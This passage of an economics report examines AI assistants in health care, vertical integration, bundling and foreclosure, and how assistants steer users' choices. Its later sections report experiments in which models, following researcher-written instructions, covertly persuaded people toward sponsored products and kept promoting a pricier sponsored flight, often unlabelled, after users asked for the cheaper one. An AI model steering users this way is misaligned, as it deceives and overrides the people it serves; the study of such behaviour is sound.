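Joining the stages can save patients time even where every stage is competitive, because they otherwise have to find a clinic, enter their insurance details and explain the cough again to each new person. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who hesitates to change tax preparers because she would have to explain her finances again. An assistant that passes on this information saves her the trouble and makes it easier to try another supplier. This can put pressure on margins without joining any companies.

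Some of the savings come from shorter phone calls to clinics. At UC San Diego Health, Amazon's telephone software cut about one minute from calls that averaged four, an Amazon spokesperson told Kayser. Amazon puts the saving at roughly 630 staff hours a week, which implies about 38,000 calls. It also says 30 percent fewer callers hung up before getting through. These are the seller's own figures, but a saving of one minute per call is plausible for software that verifies callers' identities. The saving could grow if the software also handled routine bookings and refills.

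Faster booking does less to shorten the wait for an appointment. The average wait across six specialties in 15 large US metropolitan areas rose from 21 days in 2004 to 26 in 2022 and 31 in 2025, according to AMN Healthcare's *New Survey Shows Physician Appointment Wait Times Surge* (2025). An assistant can find a cancelled appointment or suggest a video visit, but if every calendar is full, giving one patient an earlier slot makes another patient wait longer. To shorten waits for everybody, an assistant has to free up clinicians' time.

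Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to improve the handover to specialists in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the consultation, patients in two of the three groups described their symptoms to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote a referral report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot without staff help and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Doctors rated the coordination of care at 3.69 out of 5 with the chatbot's report and 1.73 without it.

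Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which saved the doctor a little over one minute. They still found communication with the doctor easier. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, against 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it, while waiting times at the hospital stayed about the same. The trial did not assign doctors at random, so the chatbot may not explain all of that difference. Doctors in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so the chatbot would probably save less where a family doctor already writes a proper referral.

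Preparation can also help the patient use a visit well. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots in the Google Health app, both using the same Gemini model. One took patients through a planned series of steps, including a list of questions for the doctor, while the other had only minimal instructions. Among patients who answered the survey, 73.8 percent felt prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57.0 percent for the plain one. The study involved 802 adults, and all of its authors worked at Google. Since everyone had a chatbot, the result reflects the value of a good procedure and does not show how much either version improved the visit.

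An assistant's effect on booking depends on what it replaces. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which an AI chatbot about HPV vaccination raised the rate of verified or scheduled appointments to 3.85 times that under usual care. It also describes a chatbot meant to interest adolescents in PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. That chatbot led to fewer clinic appointments than outreach through the adolescents' peers. In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) built an assistant with eight tools for booking, changing and cancelling appointments, but tested the software rather than its effect on patients.

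A missed handover may do the most harm at follow-up. The review *Shaping the Future of Men's Health* describes a study in which AI flagged 29.3 percent of more than 6,000 hospital encounters as medium or high risk for readmission within 30 days. The AI gave recommendations to staff who help patients arrange their care, and readmissions among the high-risk patients fell by 21 percent. Staff did the follow-up, so the drop can't be attributed to the AI alone.

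Each of these studies covers one part of the chain. Joining all the parts might save more than the separate results suggest, because the pharmacy would also use the information collected for the booking. It might also save less, because a mistake in the first stage would affect all the later ones.

### Whether customers get the savings

An integrated company may save money without lowering its prices. Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, estimated how much of the savings reached customers in US cable and satellite television. Distributors there buy regional sports channels, which show local teams' games, and some own such channels. Distributors mostly pay a monthly fee per subscriber and rarely use the simple fixed-sum contract that would have removed the double margin.

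Crawford and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2010 to model what households watched and bought, and how distributors set prices and bargained with channels over fees. They then simulated mergers and separations for 26 channels. They estimated that a distributor took into account only 79 cents of each dollar of profit at a channel it owned, rather than assuming that a merged company acts as one.

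When rules guaranteed rival distributors access to the channel, integration lowered average cable prices by 1.2 percent, or $0.67 per subscriber per month, and led distributors to carry the channel more widely. The total gain was $0.43 per household per month. Without the rules, the average gain was $0.38 to $0.39, but it was indistinguishable from zero in the four cases where the model predicted that the owner would shut out rivals. The model did not include effects on investment, which could change the result in either direction.

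Customers did get part of the saving, but the price cut of 1.2 percent is far smaller than the 40 percent in the example with five monopolists. This is partly because a sports channel is a small part of a cable package, and partly because real companies face some competition and don't coordinate perfectly after a merger.

Economists disagree about how far such results extend to other industries. In 2007, Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade surveyed the research and concluded that vertical integration was efficient in most circumstances, for consumers as well as firms. They argued that competition authorities should have to show harm before acting against it. Slade's own study of British pubs, which the survey covered, found that beer prices rose after regulation forced brewers to give up pubs they owned, probably because of double marginalisation.

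Beck and Scott Morton reread 31 older studies, most of them from that survey, and found only four with reasonably clear implications for welfare. They set aside two that were purely descriptive and six that used stock market measures, since a rival's share price falls both when a merged firm becomes more efficient and when it shuts the rival out. They also set aside four studies of markets where state laws restricted integration, and eight that compared different firms at one time, since firms that choose to integrate may differ in other ways. Seven of the remaining eleven had no clear implications for welfare. Of the last four, three found benefits and one found harm.

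Beck and Scott Morton also reviewed 17 newer studies, of which 11 found some harm and 9 found some benefit, so at least three found both. In the published version of their review (2021), they call the evidence "decidedly mixed". Their most important objection is that nobody can study the mergers that competition law deters. If the law deters the worst ones, the remaining mergers look better than those that a more lenient policy would allow.

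*Integrating the Literature* ranks studies by the strength of their methods and reaches the opposite conclusion. The studies in its strongest group found only beneficial or neutral effects. This answers the complaint about weak methods, but good methods can't correct for mergers that never took place. Lafontaine and Slade (2021), in *Presumptions in Vertical Mergers*, have since become more cautious and now consider the evidence insufficient for a general presumption about strictly vertical mergers. That seems the better reading, and it means that a company proposing to join the stages of a chain should have to explain which margin or piece of work its plan would remove.

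In an older study, Hortaçsu and Syverson found lower prices and higher sales where makers of ready-mixed concrete were vertically integrated, but they attributed the advantage to the size of the concrete businesses rather than to joint ownership. Similarly, a large assistant could offer faster bookings because it has many users and good software, whether or not it owns a clinic.

### Coordinating without owning

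Most of the time savings in a medical visit come from moving information, which independent companies can do through shared protocols and contracts. Amazon's telephone software works with phone systems that clinics already have and connects to Epic, a widely used medical record system, according to Kayser. UC San Diego Health could therefore save a minute per call without being owned by Amazon. In the Chinese trial, the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model in hospitals that OpenAI did not own.

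The same approach works outside health care. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* describes how ChatGPT users can run apps from Booking.com, Expedia and other independent companies inside a conversation. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) defends partnerships between technology platforms and AI developers as an efficient division of labour, in which the platforms supply money and computing power and the developers supply expertise. Developers usually work with several platforms, which Barnett thinks reduces the risk that any of them will shut out competitors. A clinic that takes bookings from several assistants would have similar protection.

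Owning both the assistant and the clinic still has advantages. The company can change the two together and can expect to profit from the investment. Independent clinics may hold back their best appointment times or refuse to pay for a connection that mainly benefits somebody else. Amazon's engineers develop tools with One Medical's clinicians, but they also do so with outside health systems, so at least some of what they learn doesn't require a merger.

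Coordination alone also leaves the suppliers' margins in place. The assistant can reduce them by negotiating lower prices in return for more patients, or by making prices so easy to compare that suppliers have to compete. If comparison made all five stages in the example competitive, the price would fall below what the single owner charges. But if the five monopolists kept their margins and the assistant became a sixth, adding its own fee to every visit, the total price would rise from 83.3 to 85.7. An assistant can charge such a fee only if patients and clinics have no good way to reach each other without it.

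## How power at one stage reaches the next

A company whose assistant stands between patients and clinics can charge clinics for each patient it sends them. It can also open its own clinics and send patients only to them. Economists call this foreclosure, which means denying rivals the customers or supplies they need to compete, or making these more expensive to get. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines it more broadly, as a firm's use of market power in one market to restrict output in another.

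US courts long assumed that a monopolist would want to extend its power from one market into another. From the 1950s, scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that it would usually gain nothing by doing so, and they persuaded most courts and competition agencies. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected claims against companies for doing this unless there was a "dangerous probability" that the company would monopolise the second market, as Barnett recounts.

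### The single-profit argument

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example that the legal scholar Richard Posner gave in 1976. A customer will pay up to $1 for a unit of computation, which takes one second on a computer and ten punch cards. One company has a monopoly on the computer, but anyone can make the cards for 1 cent each. If customers buy their cards on the open market, they spend 10 cents on them, and the monopolist can charge 90 cents for the computer. If the monopolist makes them buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards use up the whole dollar, so the computer has to be free. After paying 10 cents to produce the cards, the monopolist is left with the same 90 cents as before.

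The reasoning also works for products that people use separately. Suppose patients value an assistant at $50, and many doctors offer video visits for $20, which is what a visit costs to provide. Patients will pay at most $70 for the two together. After spending $20 to provide the visit, the assistant's company is left with the same $50 it could have earned from the assistant alone. The Chicago scholars concluded that a company that ties the products anyway must have some other reason, such as saving costs, removing stacked margins or charging heavy users more.

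This conclusion holds only under several conditions. The second market must be competitive, and a supplier's unit costs there must stay the same however few customers it has. The monopolist must be free to charge the full value of its own product, face no threat of later entry into its market, and make all its sales at one time. Economists have since worked out what happens when these conditions fail.

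### Driving out a rival that needs scale

Whinston gave the rival a fixed cost, so it needed enough customers to stay in business. In an illustration of his simplest case, the assistant is worth $50 to every patient and costs nothing to run. A video visit is worth $40 and costs the assistant's company $20 to provide. An independent service can provide one for $15, plus fixed costs of $3 per patient. If the company sells the assistant and the visit separately, the independent service charges just under $20, gets all the visits and makes about $2 per patient, while the company earns $50 per patient from the assistant.

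The company now sells the assistant and the visit only as a package. If a patient chooses the independent service, the company loses the profit on the assistant too, so it would accept any price above $20 rather than lose the sale. At $20, a patient would get $90 worth of services and be $70 better off. The independent service can't match that, because even if it charged only its cost of $15, a patient would be just $25 better off. It therefore has no reason to pay its fixed costs. Once the independent service is gone, the company can charge $90 for the package and earn $70 per patient instead of $50. Patients, who were about $20 better off with two suppliers, now gain nothing. The visit also costs more to provide, at $20 instead of $18.

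Bundling deters a rival only if the company can commit to it. While the independent service is open, the company earns more by selling its products separately, so a rival that expects it to go back to doing so will enter anyway. Building the bundle into the product's design makes the commitment more credible, because a design is harder to reverse than a price list. Whinston mentions accusations that IBM built extra memory into its central processors to keep out makers of compatible memory, and that Kodak designed a new film and camera in a format incompatible with rivals' products. A consultation that runs inside an assistant and uses its stored history would probably also be hard to separate from it.

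The strategy can also fail if many patients have little use for the assistant, since they will buy a visit elsewhere rather than pay for the package. More generally, Whinston found that the effect on consumers and on total welfare could be positive or negative, although all prices often rose when the rival left the market.

Posner's conclusion still holds if every use of the second product requires the first. The monopolist then benefits from competition in the second market, because cheaper and better complements let it charge more for its own product. For example, a company whose assistant was the only way to reach any clinic would benefit from having good clinics to offer. But Whinston showed that this no longer holds if customers have an inferior substitute for the first product, or if the second product has another use. Both conditions apply to medical visits, since patients can phone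 a clinic instead of using an assistant, and clinics treat many people who never use one.

### Protecting the assistant from later entry

A company may also tie a second product to its first to protect the first. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) describes a monopolist facing a rival that has a better complementary product and may later enter the monopolist's main market. The rival wants to sell both products because it could then keep more of the value its better complement creates. If the monopolist ties its own two products together, the rival can't earn enough to enter the complement market, which makes later entry into the main market less attractive.

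Microsoft's treatment of Netscape is the usual example. Netscape sold an internet browser that might have become a substitute for Windows. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows at no extra charge and made it hard for Netscape to reach users through the main distribution channels. Microsoft's browser didn't have to make money if it protected Windows.

An appointment service could pose a similar threat to a company that runs an assistant. Zocdoc already connects to clinics' calendars and has patient accounts, so it could add its own assistant. If the assistant company handled all bookings itself, it would take away the business that such a competitor could grow from. At present, Google and Amazon send bookings through Zocdoc instead, which suggests they value its connections more than they fear it as a competitor.

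Later sales can give a monopolist a reason to tie an add-on to its main product even if its main monopoly is secure. Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, studied products such as software, for which customers later buy upgrades. If an outside firm sells the first version of an add-on, it will usually sell the upgrade too, and the monopolist may be unable to collect that future profit in advance. Tying the first version keeps the upgrade business for the monopolist. The motive is stronger if changing brands is inconvenient for customers. Follow-up visits and repeat prescriptions resemble upgrades, but only loosely, because a consultation isn't a durable good.

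The effect of a tie depends heavily on whether customers can undo it. Carlton and Waldman found that if customers can add a rival's product to the package, tying has no more effect than giving the monopolist's version away. Amazon lets patients send a renewed prescription to any pharmacy, so other pharmacies can still compete at that stage.

A monopolist may gain from exclusion even if it cannot prevent later entry into its main market. In *Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred*, Fumagalli and Motta (2019) describe an incumbent that accepts lower profits now to exclude a more efficient rival. A company could therefore have reason to tie bookings to its assistant even if it expected good competing assistants to arrive.

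### When the first stage is free

The single-profit argument holds only if the monopolist can collect its profit in the market it controls. In Posner's example, suppose a regulator limits the charge for the computer to 50 cents. Customers buy ten cards for another 10 cents and keep 40 cents of the value. If the monopolist can make them buy its own cards at 5 cents each, it collects 50 cents for the computer and 50 cents for the cards. After paying 10 cents to make the cards, it has 90 cents, as much as it would have earned without the limit.

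A company that gives its product away can have the same motive. Nalebuff (2005) quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who described exclusion as a way to transfer "untapped market power" from a bottleneck to a competitive market. Many people use AI assistants without paying, so the companies that provide them might try to make money from bookings, visits or medicines instead. But a low price doesn't prove that a company has untapped market power. If people would switch to another free assistant as soon as theirs cost $5 a month, competition is keeping the price at zero, and the company has no such power to transfer.

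A company's power in another free product can also carry over to its assistant. In March 2025, Meta added its AI assistant to WhatsApp for European users, and Italy's competition authority opened an investigation. Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement?*, argues that the assistant is a separate product because people pay for similar ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. WhatsApp users can still choose those, but Meta's assistant is in an app they already open every day. A bundle can therefore begin with a messaging app even if the app's owner has no strength in health care.

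### Why a package is hard to attack one product at a time

Bundling can discourage entry even when a company isn't trying to drive out an existing rival. *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) examines a company with market power in two products. Suppose these are an assistant and a plan for video visits, and that both cost nothing to provide. Customers value each product between 0 and 1, with all values equally common, and the value they place on one is unrelated to the value they place on the other.

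If the company sells them separately, its best price for each is 0.5. Half the customers buy each product, so it earns 0.25 on each and 0.50 in total. If it sells only a package at a price P below 1, the customers who refuse are those whose two values add up to less than P. On a square with one value along each side, these customers fill a triangle with an area of P²/2. The company therefore earns

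P × (1 − P²/2),

which is highest at P = √(2/3), or about 0.816. Two thirds of customers buy the package, and the company earns 0.544. This is 9 percent more than from separate sales.

The effect on a newcomer is much larger. Suppose it offers an identical visit plan, also without costs, and the incumbent leaves its prices where they are. Against separate products, the newcomer can charge just under 0.5, win all the customers for visits and earn almost 0.25. Against the package, a newcomer that charges p wins only people who value visits at more than p and the assistant at less than 0.816 − p. Its revenue is

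p × (1 − p) × (0.816 − p).

Against the package, the newcomer can earn at most 0.11, by charging about 0.30. That is less than half of what it would earn against the separate products. If starting up costs 0.15, the newcomer will enter against the separate products but not against the package. If it enters anyway, the incumbent still earns about 0.36 with the package, compared with 0.25 from the assistant alone.

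The assumption of fixed prices matters because if the incumbent could instantly match any price cut on the visit plan, a newcomer with an identical product would earn nothing even if the incumbent sold its products separately. Nalebuff argues that bundling protects both products without requiring a low price for each, and that this protection is worth much more than the direct gain from bundling.

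Prime's free message visits have some of this effect. An independent telehealth service has to win over people who already get visits for many common conditions with their shopping subscription. Those who want Prime for its deliveries would pay the same subscription fee even if they saw another doctor. The independent service can still compete for patients with other conditions and for people without Prime.

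### Ability and incentive

These models show that foreclosure can be profitable, but not whether it would be for a particular company. To find out, competition authorities usually ask whether the company could shut rivals out and whether it would earn more by doing so.

Suppose a company that runs an AI assistant earns $20 when a patient uses it to book an independent clinic and $60 when the patient books one of the company's own. If the company hides the independent clinics, some patients who would have booked them will switch to the company's clinics, and the rest will book nothing through the assistant. For every 100 independent bookings it blocks this way, the company loses $2,000 in fees and earns $60 from each patient who switches, so it earns more overall if more than a third of them switch.

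Now add a pharmacy that earns the company $15 per visit, but only from patients of its own clinic. Each patient who moves is worth $75, so the threshold falls to 20/75, or 27 percent. But patients who can't find their clinic may also take other business elsewhere, such as their shopping or a subscription. If each lost booking costs the company another $30, hiding the clinics pays only if

75d − 30 × (1 − d) > 20,

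where d is the share of patients who move. The threshold then rises to 50/105, or 48 percent.

| What the company does | Share of bookings that must move | Profit on 100 bookings if 40 move |
|---|---|---|
| Lists independent clinics | Not applicable | $2,000 |
| Hides them and earns $60 per visit at its own clinic | 33% | $2,400 |
| Hides them and also earns $15 from its pharmacy | 27% | $3,000 |
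| Hides them, but each lost booking also costs $30 of other business | 48% | $1,200 |

A wider bundle therefore makes each captured patient more valuable, but it also gives the company more to lose if patients leave. In this example, the two effects cancel out if each lost booking costs the company just $7.50 of other business. Amazon has a lot of shopping revenue to protect, which could make it careful about annoying patients, but only if they would shop elsewhere over a missing clinic. Amazon loses little if someone phones the clinic and keeps using Amazon for everything else.

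Patients are more likely to leave if they notice that their clinic is missing. But patients who just need a doctor to look at a rash this week may book the company's clinic without knowing there were others. In that case, hiding other clinics would shift many bookings to the company's clinic and put little of its other business at risk.

The company might not have to hide any clinics. If 40 percent of patients would move, hiding independent clinics would earn it $24 per booking, so it could instead demand slightly more than that from each one to stay on the list. With the pharmacy, it could demand more than $30, even though the clinics have nothing to do with the pharmacy.

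Clinic capacity can still limit all of this. Waits are already long in large US metropolitan areas, so the company's own clinics may not have enough doctors for the extra patients. Hiding independent clinics would then mostly lead to lost bookings. Clinics with full calendars can also refuse to pay, since they don't need the patients.

### Foreclosure through access to AI models

Some rivals depend on the assistant's company for the AI model itself. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a supplier that sells access to its AI model and also has its own application. The supplier can put rival developers at a disadvantage without refusing them access or charging them more, by giving them slower responses, tighter limits or fewer features than its own application gets.

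Besanson assumes one supplier of access to an AI model and several identical rivals that develop applications with it. Each application's quality is a weighted average of the quality of its access to the model and the developer's own effort. The weight on access is α, so a higher α means the developer depends more on the supplier. The supplier first sets the price and quality of access, and better access costs it more to provide. Rivals then decide whether to enter. Those that enter choose their effort and prices, and users pick an application.

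Worse access for rivals brings the supplier more users for its own application, but also loses it access fees because fewer rivals enter. Besanson finds that the supplier gives its own application better access if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side measures what the supplier gains in users by favouring itself. Here m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's share of users, and s is each rival's share. The right side measures the access fees at risk. Here p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η is how strongly entry responds to quality, and q is the quality that rivals get.

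A supplier has a stronger incentive to give rival applications worse access to its AI model if its own application is profitable and if quality depends heavily on the model. The incentive is weaker if selling access is lucrative or rivals are quick to leave. Poor access also leaves rival developers with fewer users, so they have less to gain from improving their applications and put in less effort.

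Besanson applied the model to public data from April 2026. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the calculated gap was 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic made about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses and developers, so it had more to lose by giving them poor access. Besanson presents these numbers as a comparison of risks, not as estimates, but they may not be reliable even as a comparison. With the values the paper states for Google, the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.08, whatever Google's share of users. The model is more useful for identifying what strengthens the incentive than for measuring it. Nobody had systematically measured the actual gaps. Besanson proposes doing so by sending identical requests through a company's own application and through its API.

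This result applies to some of an assistant's competitors but not to others. It applies to a start-up that builds a health assistant on OpenAI's model, because the start-up competes with ChatGPT but depends on OpenAI for much of its quality. It does not apply to a clinic that takes bookings through ChatGPT. The clinic's doctors can treat a rash equally well if OpenAI's servers are slow, but they need patients to find them. Besanson has a separate result for this case, in which an assistant chooses between its company's services and others. The assistant's bias towards its company's services grows with the profit on them, with users' inattention and with the difficulty of checking the choice afterwards. Only tests of actual rankings can show whether companies act on that incentive.

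The assumption of a single supplier fits the consumer market less well. Many people who ask assistants about their health use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and developers can use software that sends requests to several companies' models. Besanson acknowledges that such software weakens the incentive to discriminate. But a supplier can attract developers with good access, then make it worse once they have built their products around its model. If a developer would earn 100 with another supplier but would have to spend 30 to switch, the current supplier can worsen access until the developer earns only 70.

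Companies have also cut off access. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped supplying its models to Windsurf, a coding start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy it in April 2025. Anthropic was then expanding its own coding product, though one of its executives explained the decision by saying it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Brookings doubts that such refusals can eliminate a rival while other suppliers offer comparable models. It also warns that the few large suppliers all have policies that restrict competitors and are all moving into applications.

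A company that could favour its partner may choose not to. Microsoft controls Windows and widely used office software. It could have kept its Copilot assistant tied to the models of its partner OpenAI, but in March 2026 it made Anthropic's Claude available in several parts of Copilot. Besanson attributes this to pressure from competitors and regulatory scrutiny in Europe.

### When integration adds competition

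A company that is weak at one stage can increase competition there by combining its product at that stage with its other products. Barnett sees Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example because it helped OpenAI launch a service that now competes with Google's search engine. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, but the companies relaxed this requirement in January 2025 and dropped it entirely in October. Barnett also argues that foreclosure harms consumers only if the excluded rival is at least as efficient as the company excluding it, and that using the law to protect a less efficient rival would harm customers.

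The bundling example supports part of this argument. A newcomer with only a visit plan earns 0.11 against the package, but one that offers both products can charge slightly less than 0.816 and earn almost 0.544. The package is therefore a barrier only to firms with one product. Google and Zocdoc can together offer a chain that neither had alone, and shared protocols make such combinations easier. Once two packages compete, a company that loses a customer loses the margin on every product in its package, which pushes it to cut prices. In Whinston's model that pressure drove out the independent service, but here it benefits patients as long as both companies stay in the market.

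Even a package meant to keep out newcomers can be good for customers. Salinger (2011), in *Tying and Bundling in a Nearly Contestable Market*, considers an incumbent constrained mainly by the threat of entry. If the incumbent has slightly lower unit costs than potential entrants, it may prefer to sell only the package. To keep them out, it must charge no more for the package than an entrant would charge for one of the products. People who want both then get the second at no extra cost. Salinger also notes that firms without much market power sell packages. Southwest Airlines, for instance, included two checked bags in every ticket price at the time, even for passengers who had none.

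Kobayashi (2005) surveyed the research in *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?* and found that most models had two products and two firms, often with a complete monopoly over one product. The models usually left out ordinary reasons for bundling, such as lower costs, and few economists had tested their assumptions. The same criticism applies to Besanson's model, which has a single supplier and untested parameters. This is a good reason not to treat every bundle as an attempt to exclude rivals, but it doesn't show that bundles are harmless. A study of a particular assistant would have to measure how many patients switch clinics when theirs disappears from the assistant's list, and how many stop using the assistant.

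Competition between bundles also helps patients more than it helps independent clinics. A clinic can pay Zocdoc to appear in Gemini, and it can do without Amazon's assistant as long as enough patients come through Gemini and by telephone. If every large assistant had its own clinics, the companies might still compete hard on price and waiting times, but none would have much reason to send patients to an independent clinic.

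## How an assistant steers choices

Before an assistant recommends a clinic for a rash, its software finds some clinics and misses others, puts them in order, cuts the list to a few and describes each one. The patient then chooses from the list or approves a single booking. Every step can steer the patient towards a particular clinic. The company behind the assistant may have a motive to exclude rivals, but steering doesn't require one, because AI models can favour an option for reasons as trivial as its place in a list.

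### Which suppliers the assistant finds

An assistant can book only a clinic that its search returns. The search may leave a clinic out because the booking tool covers only clinics the company owns, or because suppliers have to pay a commission to appear in the results.

The Autorité de la concurrence recorded which sites ChatGPT and Gemini consulted when asked for shopping advice. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it asked each assistant 350 questions about electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels, and followed up 200 of them with a request for offers and prices from French retailers. It ran the test through the two companies' APIs with web search switched on.

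The assistants searched different parts of the web. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 opening questions. Gemini's most common source was YouTube, which it consulted for 68. For the follow-up questions, Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo 174 times and ChatGPT 32 times, so a retailer with good prices on Idealo would probably be easier to find through Gemini. ChatGPT also often searched in English when the question was in French, which brought up more English-language sources.

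The test can't establish that Gemini used YouTube because Google owns both, which would be self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own services). YouTube has a great many product reviews, ChatGPT also consulted it for 30 of the same questions, and Gemini used it little for the follow-ups.

Users could not rely on the links in an answer to show what the assistant had read. ChatGPT cited Reddit in only two answers to the opening questions, and Gemini's text contained no citations, though the accompanying data listed its sources. The Autorité warns that its results have no statistical significance and that the apps may behave differently from the APIs.

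### How order and labels change the pick

The order of products in a list can decide which one an assistant buys. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a mock online shop with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product types, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

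All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle. If Claude bought a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, it would buy the same product about five times as often from the middle of the top row.

The researchers estimated a score for each product, with the chance of a purchase proportional to *e* raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, while the price subtracts 1.623 × ln(price). A seller who moves up a row can therefore multiply the price by

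e^(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.1

and sell as often as before. The table gives this price increase for each model, along with the effect of two labels on a product that would otherwise sell 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Share with a "Sponsored" label | Share with an "Overall Pick" label | Price increase that a top-row place offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | About 113% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | About 91% |
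| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | About 17% |

The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced sales, which offsets some of what an advertiser gains from the position it buys. The shop itself gives out the "Overall Pick" label, so a shop that sells its own products could give it to them, and the models would treat it as a strong recommendation.

These effects are largest when the user leaves the decision open. The newest of the models made almost no mistakes when told to stay within a budget or buy a certain brand. But telling the models to ignore position did not reduce their bias much, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top, so a supplier could suddenly lose customers though no one decided to demote it.

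Newer models are still influenced by the order in which options are listed. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools with different descriptions. When both descriptions were neutral, GPT-5.4-mini picked the first tool 94 percentage points more often than the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59 points. Both models also chose tools with sales-heavy descriptions disproportionately often.

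A small price difference can nevertheless cancel a strong preference between otherwise equal options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how large that difference must be. An option's position was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price for the price-sensitive models, 14 percent for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 percent for two models that largely ignored price. The lower figures are far below the doubling that Allouah and colleagues found for two of their models, so position bias depends on the model and the task. For an insured patient who pays the same at every clinic, there may be no price difference to offset the bias.

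None of these experiments used GPT-6 models, so they can't show how large the biases were in the leading assistants at the end of 2026.

### How many options it compares

An assistant could compare far more suppliers than a person would have time for. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), tested whether assistants do this in a simulated market. AI models acting for up to 100 customers dealt with models representing 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, and an order had value only if it included all of them. The customer's benefit was that value minus the price.

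When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 in the restaurant market reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do.

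The models also favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepting the third. Position in the search results made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so for these models a fast reply mattered more than a high rank.

This habit would help a company that owns both an assistant and clinics, because its booking system can probably answer first. An independent clinic with an earlier appointment could lose the patient even though nobody had ranked it lower. The company could prevent this by having its software collect all the offers before the model sees any of them. In either case, the patient would see only the finished booking.

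### How it describes them

People and models react differently to order and wording. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a real catalogue. Some used a search page, and others talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways.

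| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, first in the list, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first had little effect on the share of people who chose one, but persuasion more than doubled it. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to that share. Results were similar across the five models.

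The experiment shows how far an assistant can redirect people, but it gives less evidence of how much they lose. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no worse than the others. People who had been persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After they learned about the promotion, the share who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower. A real sponsor may be paying because its product is expensive or hard to sell, and the losses could then be larger.

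Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an earlier study by Wu and colleagues to test a more expensive choice. They gave models standing instructions from a travel site with airline sponsors, then had a user ask for a flight. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. When the user asked to book the cheaper airline by name, the models still brought up the sponsored one in 42 percent of cases. In 72 percent of those, they didn't clearly label it as sponsored.

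The two experiments show that many models will follow a company's instructions to promote something. They don't show that assistant companies give such instructions, because the researchers wrote the ones used in both experiments.

An assistant can steer choices through the questions it asks as well as its descriptions of the options. A patient asked "Do you want to be seen today?" may accept a video visit, while one asked "Which clinic do you usually go to?" is led back to their own doctor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering in a synthetic test without human shoppers, so it can't show how often people would be swayed.

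### Choosing or only approving

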